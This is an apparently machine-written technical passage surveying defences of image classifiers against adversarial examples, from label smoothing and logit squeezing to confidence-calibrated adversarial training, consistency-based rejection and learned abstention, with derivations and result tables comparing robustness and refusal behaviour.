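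The same study tested changes not used in training. When 26% of the pixel values in CIFAR-10 images were randomly swapped, a small network with weight decay was 63.1% accurate, compared with 31.7% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Weight decay doesn't account for the whole difference, because the small network also had only 0.4% as many parameters and was trained with label smoothing. Under PGD, the small network was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate with weight decay than without it at limits below 16/255, and less accurate at larger limits.

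The small network also did better on fooling images, but only against a weak attack. When the attacker took a single step of 16/255 from random noise, the network's confidence never reached 50%, so a threshold at that level would have rejected every image. After 50 smaller steps, the images had begun to resemble the training classes, and confidence ranged from 41% to 81%. The version without weight decay had 32% to 63% confidence on its own fooling images, so weight decay did not make such images easier to reject.

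Weight decay also matters for networks trained on attacks. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), networks with different amounts of weight decay reached the same clean accuracy but differed in robustness, and the largest of the three values tested, $5\times10^{-4}$, gave the most robust network. Tuning weight decay on clean accuracy alone would miss this difference.

### What label smoothing does to a threshold

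With ten classes, label smoothing sets these targets:

| Strength $\alpha$ | True class | Each other class | Ideal gap between their logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | $\ln 91\approx4.5$ |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | $\ln 11\approx2.4$ |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.095 | $\ln 1.53\approx0.4$ |

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the targets, and the ideal gap is the logarithm of their ratio. Without smoothing, the targets are 1 and 0, no finite gap is large enough, and training keeps widening it. (Some authors divide $\alpha$ among the wrong classes only, which gives targets of 0.90 and 0.011 at a strength of 0.1.)

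A fixed threshold of 0.9 would barely accept a perfectly fitted picture at a strength of 0.1, and would refuse every such picture at 0.5. The designer therefore has to move the threshold. If the top class has a true probability of $p$, a network that fits the smoothed labels perfectly gives it

$$(1-\alpha)\,p+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

A threshold of 0.9 on the true probability therefore becomes 0.82 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.50 at a strength of 0.5. Once the designer adjusts the threshold, smoothing can change which inputs the network refuses only where the network fits the data imperfectly, as it presumably does on attacked pictures.

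### The gap and the gradient

A smaller gap between logits should make a network easier to fool, since the attacker has less of a lead to overcome. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, worked out when shrinking the gap can help anyway. If the logits change almost linearly near a picture, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker does best by moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that favours wrong class $j$ over true class $y$. This reduces the true class's lead by $\epsilon$ times the summed absolute differences between the two logits' gradients, so the attack succeeds only if

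$$\epsilon>\frac{z_y-z_j}{\lVert\nabla_xz_y-\nabla_xz_j\rVert_1}$$

Suppose the lead is 4.5 and the denominator is 150. The attacker then needs to change each pixel by 0.03, or about 8/255. If smoothing cuts the lead to 2.4 and the denominator to 100, a change of 0.024 is enough, so the network is easier to fool. If the denominator falls to 40 instead, the attacker needs 0.06. Dividing all the logits by a constant shrinks the lead and the denominator equally, so the required change stays the same. A Lipschitz penalty has the same weakness, because scaling down the network's outputs is enough to satisfy it.

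Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrinks both the correct class's lead in the logits and the gradients, but the gradients much more. They hoped that shrinking the logits directly, for example with label smoothing, would have the same effect. Under a 40-step attack on MNIST, accuracy was 0% with label smoothing alone, about 11% after training with Gaussian noise alone, and 77% with both, compared with 93% for adversarial training. They think the regulariser flattens the gradients only at the training images, and the noise extends this effect to the area around them.

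### Robustness that faded under longer attacks

In 2019 these methods looked like a possible replacement for adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean pictures with label smoothing and no other defence. It kept more than 40% accuracy against a 10-step attack, nearly as much as an adversarially trained network. They then ran longer attacks:

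| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 75.8% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 34.4% | 45.3% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 7.2% | 45.2% |
| SPSA | 8.9% | 45.4% |

Smoothing had mainly slowed the attack's search. The early result also didn't carry over to other datasets, where the 10-step attack left only 0.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 4.4% on house numbers. More of the robustness remained when the attacker could not see the network. A 1,000-step attack built on a separately trained smoothed network left 60.8% accuracy.

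Mixup did worse. It raised accuracy under a single-step attack from 6.1% to 30.8%, but accuracy fell to zero under a 10-step attack. Kannan and colleagues had already measured accuracy under attack on ImageNet at 0.1% for mixup and 1.6% for label smoothing.

Shafahi and colleagues reported stronger results on CIFAR-10 by combining smoothing with Gaussian noise. Their network kept over 73% accuracy against black-box attacks, compared with 64% for adversarial training. The comparison is loose because they took the 64% from Mądry and colleagues' original paper instead of running their own attack on both networks. At the smoothing strength they used, 0.95, a perfectly fitted network would have only 14.5% confidence in a right answer. Any useful threshold would have to lie between 10%, the confidence of a uniform guess, and 14.5%.

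A 20-step attack with full access to the network reduced accuracy to 52.3% for a network trained with squeezing and noise, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Lengthening the attack to 1,000 steps reduced the squeezed network's accuracy to 40.9%. Shafahi and colleagues thought gradient masking unlikely, because an attack with no limit on the size of its changes reduced accuracy to zero and the loss looked smooth around eight test pictures. Neither check rules out mistakes that a longer search would find.

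Others had already shown that attacks with few steps can make a network look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a published ImageNet network for which Kannan and colleagues' paper claimed 27.9% accuracy under attack. Using up to 1,000 steps, they reduced its accuracy to 0.6% and made it predict the wrong class they had chosen 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased networks.

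Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the cheaper penalties as well, training those networks themselves because Kannan and colleagues had not released any. Their strongest attack on MNIST took 200 large steps from each of 10,000 starting points, where the usual attack took 40 small steps from one. On CIFAR-10 they used 400 steps and 100 starting points, with a limit of 16/255. The table gives accuracy under attack:

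| Training | MNIST, usual attack | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, usual attack | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, with noise | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing, with noise | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Half clean and half attacked pictures | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same, with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |

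Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing kept almost none of their apparent robustness. Earlier results had already suggested gradient masking, because the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing was 54.1% accurate under SPSA, compared with 70.6% under the usual PGD attack. Adversarial logit pairing kept a gain of 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points in this comparison, but it trains on adversarial images, so it is not a generic method.

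Generic penalties may still help when added to adversarial training. When Summers and Dinneen combined adversarial training with light smoothing, a form of mixup and logit pairing, the CIFAR-10 network kept 51.1% accuracy under the 1,000-step attack, compared with 45.2% for adversarial training alone. The advantage was smaller under SPSA, at 47.9% against 45.4%, and they took this as a sign of some gradient masking. Clean accuracy fell from 75.8% to 68.5%.

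### Better accuracy, worse refusals

In all these tests, a wrong answer counts as a failure whatever its confidence. A regularised network that is easy to fool could still be useful if it gave its mistakes low confidence. The evidence suggests that networks trained with label smoothing do not do this, even without an attacker.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks that differed only in the amount of label smoothing. Smoothing could slightly reduce the error rate when the networks answered every input. But as the networks refused more of their least certain cases, the smoothed ones soon made more errors than the unsmoothed ones at the same coverage, and stronger smoothing made this worse. To keep errors below 1% of answers on ImageNet, the smoothed networks had to refuse almost every input. In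 one street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed network was highly confident.

Xia and colleagues trace the problem to the gradient of the loss. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ and $p_k$ the network's estimate. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient for logit $z_k$ is $p_k-q_k$. Smoothing replaces $q_k$ with $(1-\alpha)q_k+\alpha/K$, which adds $\alpha(q_k-1/K)$ to the gradient. For the network's top class, $q_k$ is one minus the probability of error, $e$, so the addition is

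$$\alpha\left(1-e-\frac1K\right)$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive addition to the gradient pushes the top logit down. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the addition is 0.089 for a picture that the network has a 99% chance of classifying correctly, and 0.040 if the chance is 50%. If the chance is zero, the addition is $-0.01$, which pushes the logit up slightly. Smoothing therefore reduces confidence most on the answers that are most likely to be right. Results on held-out pictures are consistent with this. At the same confidence, wrong answers from a smoothed network had higher top logits than right ones, while in an ordinary network the two were about equal.

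Unfamiliar pictures made the damage worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and set each network's threshold so that it answered 10% of the mixture:

| Smoothing strength | Photographs answered | Errors on them | Sketches answered | Errors on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,940 | 94 (1.2%) | 1,148 | 74 (6.4%) |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 (2.3%) | 1,666 | 296 (17.8%) |
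| 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 (3.3%) | 2,280 | 549 (24.1%) |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 (3.8%) | 2,362 | 647 (27.4%) |

The strongest smoothing doubled the number of sketches that got past the threshold and increased total errors from 168 to 905, even though the network answered fewer photographs. The hypothesis was that generic regularisation makes strange inputs look more unusual to the network, but here it made them look more ordinary. Sketches are not attacks, but the increase in confident misclassifications is early evidence against smoothing as a defence.

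The proposed repair replaces confidence with a *normalised* top logit. It subtracts the mean from the logits and then computes

$$\frac{\max_kz_k}{\left(\sum_k|z_k|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The designer chooses $p$ on held-out data. Suppose $p=2$ and two pictures have logits of $(3,-1,-1,-1)$ and $(4,1,-2.5,-2.5)$. Both have a confidence of 0.95, but dividing each top logit by the 2-norm of its logits gives scores of 0.87 and 0.74. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore refuse only the second picture, which has the higher top logit. In smoothed networks, a high top logit at a given confidence suggests a mistake, and normalisation recovered most of what smoothing had lost. It did little for networks trained without smoothing, where a high top logit at a given confidence does not suggest a mistake.

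The repair makes label smoothing usable for abstention, but it was tested on natural mistakes rather than attacks, and an attacker who knows the new score can target it directly. Many published ImageNet networks use label smoothing by default, sometimes without their papers mentioning it, so anyone adding a threshold to such a network should check how it was trained. Xia and colleagues also cite evidence that mixup can harm abstention.

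### Variation regularisation

Most of the methods so far came from ordinary machine learning. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* instead derives a penalty from a bound on how much worse a network can do when the attack changes. Training uses a *source* threat model $S$, and the attacker uses a larger *target* threat model $T$ that allows everything in $S$ and more. The *variation* of a network's features $h$ over a threat model $N$ is the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of a picture, averaged over pictures:

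$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

The bound takes three steps:

1. Take the most damaging version of a picture under $S$ and the most damaging under $T$. The target allows both, so on average their features are at most $V(h,T)$ apart.
2. If the final classifier stretches distances by a factor of at most $\sigma$, and the loss changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of distance, the two losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times the distance between the features.
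3. Averaging over pictures limits the difference between the expected losses $L_T$ and $L_S$:

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The designer doesn't know $T$ and so can't measure $V(h,T)$. The theory therefore assumes that $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for some *expansion function* $s$, which goes to zero as its argument goes to zero. Reducing variation over the known attack then tightens the bound for the unknown one. The paper proves that such a function exists for certain linear features and $\ell_p$ attacks, but not for neural networks in general. In measurements on 315 saved versions of a network for each source attack, target variation stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope, which is encouraging for the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks measured.

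The theory offers no such help to a designer who names no perturbation at all. If $S$ contains only the unaltered picture, every network has zero source variation, including networks that vary wildly over $T$. Variation regularisation therefore adds its penalty to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}J(\theta,x',y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\right]$$

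The experiments used the logits as the features. Each row below compares a network trained without the penalty to one trained with it. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly. The last column counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack tested, including larger $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes and recolouring.

| Network and source attack | Clean accuracy | Source or spatial attack | All attacks |
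|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, $\ell_2$ | 88.5% → 85.2% | 0.8% → 34.4% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.8% → 72.9% | 4.4% → 18.6% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 85.9% → 72.7% | 2.3% → 25.3% | 1.1% → 14.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, $\ell_2$ | 60.9% → 51.5% | 1.8% → 5.1% | 0.4% → 3.1% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, $\ell_\infty$ | 80.6% → 78.0% | 34.3% → 42.4% | 25.7% → 31.8% |

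Accuracy on the source attack stayed level or rose slightly, so testing with that attack alone would have missed most of the benefit. But the penalty often reduced clean accuracy by about ten points, and on CIFAR-10 the attacks together still fooled the networks on more than 85% of pictures. The networks gave an answer for every input, so the results don't show whether a threshold would have caught the remaining mistakes.

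Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, removed the assumption that the new attack includes the old one. For any two threat models $C_1$ and $C_2$, where the first causes the higher loss, their bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a sample of $n$ pictures:

$$L_1-L_2\le\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert z(x')-z(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert z(x')-z(x_i)\rVert_2\right)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

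$M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and $M_2$ is the maximum loss. With 10,000 pictures, a maximum loss of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is only about 0.014, so the logit distances matter most. The designer can reduce the distance for the known attack, but the bound also contains the distance for the unknown attack, which is not guaranteed to shrink too.

The penalty is the greatest distance between a picture's logits and those of any permitted altered version. It resembles adversarial logit pairing, introduced in 2018, but the search maximises the logit distance instead of the classification loss. Dai and colleagues tested it on networks trained first against one attack and then against new ones as researchers discover them. For a sequence of $\ell_2$, spatial and recolouring attacks, it raised the share of pictures classified correctly under all three by 5.48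 percentage points.

They also tried a version that needs less compute. It compares each picture with a randomly noisy copy, so the penalty itself doesn't use an attack. Adding this penalty to the initial adversarial training improved robustness to attacks the network had not seen. Random noise was not enough when the network later had to learn a new attack without losing its resistance to earlier ones. In that setting, the penalty that searches for the worst change raised accuracy against all the attacks together by up to 7.85 points.

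## Training a model to be unsure near attacks

Most of the penalties so far treat every training picture alike, and label smoothing lowers confidence most where the network is likely to be right. A more direct approach is to attack the network during training and teach it to be unsure about the attacked pictures. Stutz and colleagues' version, *confidence-calibrated adversarial training* (CCAT), trains on one specific attack, so it is not generic regularisation. They hope the network will also be unsure about attacks not used in training, so that a threshold can reject those too.

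### One training step

Each step uses a batch of 100 labelled pictures:

1. Leave half of the pictures unaltered, with their ordinary labels.
2. For each picture in the other half, search for the permitted change $\delta$ that gives some wrong class the highest possible probability.
3. Compute a weight $\lambda$ that falls as the change gets larger.
4. Replace the picture's label with a mixture of the true label and an even split over all $K$ classes.
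5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and the targets, on both halves.

For a picture $x$ with true class $y$, the search, the weight and the target for class $k$ are

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{j\neq y}\,p_j(x+\delta')$$

$$\lambda=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho},\qquad \tilde y_k=\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[k=y]+\frac{1-\lambda}{K}$$

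Ordinary adversarial training differs in two places. Its search lowers the true class's probability, and its target for the attacked picture is the true label at full strength. The CCAT target looks like label smoothing, except that the amount of smoothing depends on the size of the change. The constant $\rho$ sets how quickly the true label fades. Stutz and colleagues use $\rho=10$, which with ten classes gives these targets:

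| Size of the change | $\lambda$ | True class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $0.05\epsilon$ | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| $0.1\epsilon$ | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| $0.2\epsilon$ | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| $0.5\epsilon$ | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| $\epsilon$ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

### Why doubt might extend further than confidence

Adversarial training rewards high confidence in the true class everywhere inside the perturbation ball, but rewards no particular behaviour outside it. The network cannot stay confident in that class in every direction, because some directions lead to images of other classes. Between an image of a 2 and an image of a 7, for example, the prediction has to change somewhere. If the network is confident just before and just after that point, an attacker who goes slightly beyond the ball finds a confident mistake.

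An even split over the classes can continue in any direction without contradiction. The steep decay also helps because the target is already almost flat from the middle of the ball outwards, and the simplest continuation is to stay flat. Stutz and colleagues blended pairs of test digits and plotted the model's confidence as one digit changed into the other. With CCAT, the prediction soon became an even split over all ten digits, while with adversarial training, confidence stayed high even on meaningless blends.

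They also prove that CCAT can avoid a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose the data contain only two points, exactly $\epsilon$ apart and with different labels, and 30% of the data lie on the first. Adversarial training has to fit both labels at both points, so the best it can do is predict the more common label everywhere, which gives an error rate of 30%. CCAT's target for a point moved by $\epsilon$ is an even split between the two labels, which favours neither. The unaltered half of the batch then determines the correct label at each point, so CCAT's error rate is zero.

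The extrapolation argument can only apply at moderate distances, because the theorem of Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks still implies that confidence eventually rises again along almost any ray.

### The first results

Stutz and colleagues trained networks only on $\ell_\infty$ changes, then tested them against several other kinds of attack. Each network could refuse to answer when its confidence fell below a threshold, which was set so that it refused 1% of the clean inputs it would have classified correctly. For each kind of norm-bounded attack, they used seven methods, some with access to gradients and some without. The table gives the error rates after thresholding. The $\ell_0$ limit restricts how many pixels the attacker may change, and the border attack may repaint a frame three pixels wide. The last row is the share of random-noise images that the network accepted after an attacker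 had adjusted them.

| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| $\ell_2$, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| $\ell_1$, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| $\ell_0$, 10 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
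| Border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
| Noise accepted | 86.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

With the $\ell_\infty$ limit on MNIST raised from 0.3 to 0.4, the error rate was 100% for adversarial training and 11.9% for CCAT. CCAT also reduced accuracy less than adversarial training did. Without any attack or threshold, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for normal training.

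CCAT was weak on CIFAR-10 under larger $\ell_\infty$ changes, where its error rate was 92.4%. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked pictures, had a lower error rate there, 81.0%. But TRADES did worse than CCAT under $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ attacks, although its network had about ten times as many parameters.

Almost all of CCAT's protection comes from refusing to answer when its confidence is low. Under one strong attack on SVHN, its error rate was 91.0% when it had to answer everything and 38.5% with the threshold. For adversarial training, the threshold reduced the error rate only from 56.9% to 54.9%. A network can therefore learn to be less confident when an attack causes it to make a mistake, at least for the attacks it was tested with.

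There was already reason to doubt that those attacks were strong enough, because the measured error rate on SVHN kept rising as the search improved. The attack produced an error rate of 5.0% with 200 steps and 22.8% with 1,000 steps. When it started from a random point instead of the unaltered picture, the rate was only 5.2%, even with 2,000 steps. Bundling gave the 39.1% in the table, and a better search may well raise the rate further.

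### A stronger attack

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found that it did. Their attack searches for each wrong class separately, as MaxConfidence does but the attack by Stutz and colleagues does not. It also tries three step sizes from several starting points. They report the share of pictures that stay safe, which is one minus the robust error with rejection.

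Under $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 16/255, twice the limit used in training, the new attack cut CCAT's share of safe pictures from 62.3% to 9.1% on SVHN and from 38.2% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10. Under changes up to the training limit of 8/255, the share fell from 64.1% to 45.3% on SVHN and from 43.7% to 27.7% on CIFAR-10. The drop was smaller on MNIST, from 85.3% to 75.5% under changes of up to 0.4.

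The CIFAR-10 result is less new than the "before" figures suggest, because they come from a single attack method. The full set of attacks that Stutz and colleagues ran had already produced an error rate of 92.4% at almost the same limit. On SVHN their full set had produced only 53.1%, so the stronger attack overturned the original finding there. An adversarially trained network with an ordinary confidence threshold kept 11.8% of SVHN pictures and 10.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures safe, slightly more than CCAT did. CCAT kept its advantage only on MNIST, because the adversarially trained network kept no pictures safe there.

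Chen and colleagues call these larger changes "unseen attacks", but they tested no other norm. CCAT's results under $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ attacks therefore stand as first reported, although simple arithmetic shows that the $\ell_2$ figures are too low. A picture in SVHN or CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values. If an attacker changes each by at most 0.03, the $\ell_2$ size of the whole change is at most

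$$0.03\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.66$$

An $\ell_2$ limit of 2 therefore permits everything that the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03 permits, and more. The error rate under the $\ell_2$ attack should be at least about as high, yet the reported rate drops from 39.1% to 29.0% on SVHN and from 68.4% to 52.2% on CIFAR-10. The denominator of the error measure can shift a little between attacks, but not by enough to explain these drops. The $\ell_2$ search must have missed mistakes that the $\ell_\infty$ search found.

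The stronger attack raises the minimum further, leaving 54.7% of SVHN pictures unsafe with changes that all fit within the $\ell_2$ limit. Subtracting all of the clean pictures that were refused, about 8%, still leaves confident mistakes on roughly 47% of pictures. CCAT may still do better than adversarial training's 99.4%, but the gap is probably much smaller than 70 points.

No such check is available for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$, because most of the $\ell_\infty$ changes exceed those norms' limits. Stutz and colleagues reported that their gradient search was much harder to tune for these two norms and easily got stuck under $\ell_0$. The 3.5% error rate on SVHN is the result that most needs testing with a new attack.

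### Refusals next to ordinary pictures

The other objection is that an attacker can make CCAT refuse digits that people would read easily. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues could make it refuse 99.3% of the test digits by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

CCAT's training target explains this. With the MNIST limit of 0.3, a change of 0.02 gives the true class a target of only 0.55. On SVHN the threshold was about 0.6, and the target falls below that at $0.057\epsilon$, which is less than half a brightness level on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. Chen and colleagues also found this in experiments on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where an attacker could cause either a confident mistake or a refusal on every test picture, and the refusals needed changes of no more than 0.4 brightness levels.

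These changes are chosen to cause a refusal, so random camera noise of the same size would do less harm. Stutz and colleagues tested blurred, noisy and compressed versions of CIFAR-10 and reported an error rate of 8.5% on the pictures the network answered. That figure does not show how many pictures it refused.

CCAT did poorly when rejections were penalised. With a penalty that fell linearly from 1 to 0 as the change to the input grew, its total loss on CIFAR-10 was 99.2%, compared with 51.5% for adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

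### Refusing when nearby predictions disagree

Chen and colleagues propose a different rule, *consistent prediction-based rejection*, which ignores confidence and asks whether a small change to the input would alter the answer. It needs a network that already has some robustness, from adversarial training or TRADES. For each input, the procedure is:

1. Record the network's answer.
2. Starting from the input, take $m$ gradient steps that make this answer less likely, staying within a small distance $r$ of the input.
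3. Run the network on the result.
4. If the answer has changed, refuse. Otherwise give the recorded answer.

In effect, the defender attacks each input before answering. The distance $r$ replaces the threshold, and the designer chooses it using clean images. Setting $r$ to 0.1 lost about 1% of correct answers on MNIST, and setting it to 0.0055 (1.4/255) lost about 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

Chen and colleagues prove what this gains in the case of two classes and a perfect search. Suppose an attacker moves a picture by at most $\epsilon$ and gets a wrong answer accepted. Every point within $r$ of the altered picture must then get the same wrong answer. One of those points lies on the line back towards the original, no more than $\epsilon-r$ away from it, so the underlying network already makes a mistake at that smaller distance. A clean picture that the rule refuses must lie within $r$ of a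 boundary. The refusing model's robust error with rejection at limit $\epsilon$ is therefore no higher than the underlying network's ordinary error under attack at the limit

$$\max(r,\ \epsilon-r)$$

The rule reduces the largest change an attacker can use by $r$, and the results fit this well. The table gives the share of pictures that stay safe under changes as large as those used in training and under larger ones (0.4 on MNIST, 16/255 on the others). *Rectified confidence* is another trained refusal score, described below.

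| Method | MNIST | MNIST, larger | SVHN | SVHN, larger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 91.6% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 11.8% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| CCAT | 83.2% | 75.5% | 45.3% | 5.5% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Rectified confidence | 91.2% | 0.0% | 44.8% | 11.5% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training, consistency check | 96.1% | 90.4% | 55.8% | 14.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
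| TRADES, consistency check | 95.8% | 86.7% | 62.0% | 18.7% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

The 5.5% for CCAT comes from combining the new attack with others. On MNIST, subtracting 0.1 from 0.4 reduces the attacker's budget to 0.3, the limit the network was trained to withstand, and the share of safe pictures rises from zero to 90.4%. On the colour pictures, subtracting 1.4/255 from 16/255 leaves 14.6/255, still far above the training limit of 8/255, and the share rises by only a few points. A larger $r$ would reduce the budget further, but more clean pictures would be refused.

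The consistency check also refuses less readily than CCAT. Under the linear penalty for refusals, its total loss on CIFAR-10 was 46.4% with the adversarially trained network. But it takes more computation. With ten steps, each answer requires twelve forward and ten backward passes through the network, while an ordinary classifier needs one forward pass.

An attacker who knows the rule must find a wrong answer that survives the defender's own search. That search has no simple gradient, so Chen and colleagues treated its output as equal to its input when computing gradients, and looked for changes that made a wrong class likely both before and after the search. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the share of safe pictures from 60.7% under a standard set of attacks to 57.4%. All the attacks aimed specifically at this rule come from its designers, and CCAT's designers missed a great deal even though they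 also tested their own defence carefully.

### Learning when to refuse

The consistency check had appeared four years earlier as a baseline. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, compared it with a network that learns to refuse. Their method, CARL, adds an "abstain" class $a$ to the ordinary ones. One of its two training losses for an attacked picture $\tilde x$ is

$$-\ln\big(p_y(\tilde x)+p_a(\tilde x)\big)$$

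If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.05 and "abstain" 0.90, this loss is 0.05, while the ordinary loss would be 3.0. The alternative multiplies $-\ln p_y(\tilde x)$ by $-\ln p_a(\tilde x)$, which is also small when either probability is close to 1. Training adds two terms to either loss. The first is the usual loss on clean pictures, where abstaining counts as a mistake, and the second is a generic penalty on how sharply the true class's lead changes with the input, which was found to improve generalisation.

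Good attacks to train on were hard to find. Searching for them by maximising the training loss directly led to gradient masking, and a network trained against attacks that used one substitute for that loss tended to be weak against attacks that used another. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore picked the attack at random at each training step and tested the trained network with six attacks.

The results on CIFAR-10, all with $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, depend on how much the network refuses. The two CARL networks below gave attacks the same weight in training but used different losses:

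| Method | Clean pictures answered correctly | Clean pictures refused | Confident mistakes under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no refusal | 77.1% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| CARL, summed probabilities | 82.1% | 3.7% | 55.2% |
| Consistency check within 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 29.2% |
| CARL, multiplied logarithms | 64.4% | 34.3% | 28.2% |

At a refusal rate of about one third on clean pictures, CARL did slightly better than the consistency check on both counts, even though it was tested against six attacks and the check against only one. When CARL refused few clean pictures, it made more mistakes under attack than a network that could not refuse, though it was more accurate on clean pictures. The CARL network trained with summed probabilities accepted every picture of pure noise, while the other CARL network refused almost all of them. For a system that has to answer most ordinary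 inputs, these figures give little reason to train the refusal jointly.

*Rectified confidence*, which Tianyu Pang and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a correction to the confidence instead of a new class. When the network gives its top class more than half of the probability, that class is right exactly when the true class has more than half. The true class's probability would therefore separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly in these cases. The true class of a new input is unknown, so a second output learns a factor between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by the confidence to estimate that probability. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the estimate was no better overall than ordinary confidence from an adversarially trained network, as the table above shows. An attacker can raise the learned factor together with the confidence.

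### Methods from 2025 and 2026

CCAT and CARL attack only ordinary pictures during training. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that a detector trained on attacked points of only one kind, ordinary or unfamiliar, was still open to attacks on the other. Training on both kinds worked better. CCAT accepted 0% of adjusted noise, which suggests that low confidence learned near ordinary pictures can sometimes extend to unfamiliar ones, but that figure comes from the same search that missed mistakes elsewhere.

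Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the original labels of pictures that an $\ell_\infty$ attack has altered to mislead both networks. The system refuses to answer when the verifier gives the classifier's answer too low a probability. With the thresholds used, it refuses about 5% of clean pictures.

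They then collected attacked pictures that fooled the classifier and counted how many got past the verifier. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, about 57% got past it under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, including two search methods not used in training, and about 95% did under an $\ell_2$ attack with a limit of 3. CCAT was meant to avoid such narrow protection. The protection here comes from a network that learns to be confident on attacked pictures, so the result is consistent with the argument of Stutz and colleagues.

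The size of the change may also matter. An $\ell_2$ change of 3, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each pixel value by about 14/255, well beyond the 8/255 used in training. STL-10 photographs are larger, so at full size the same total alters each value by about 5/255, and only 37.6% of the attacked pictures got past the defence.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many forms of adversarial training under the same conditions. It found that several made networks more accurate under attack but worse at giving their mistakes lower confidence than their correct answers. The network with the highest accuracy under attack may therefore be poor at choosing which inputs to refuse.

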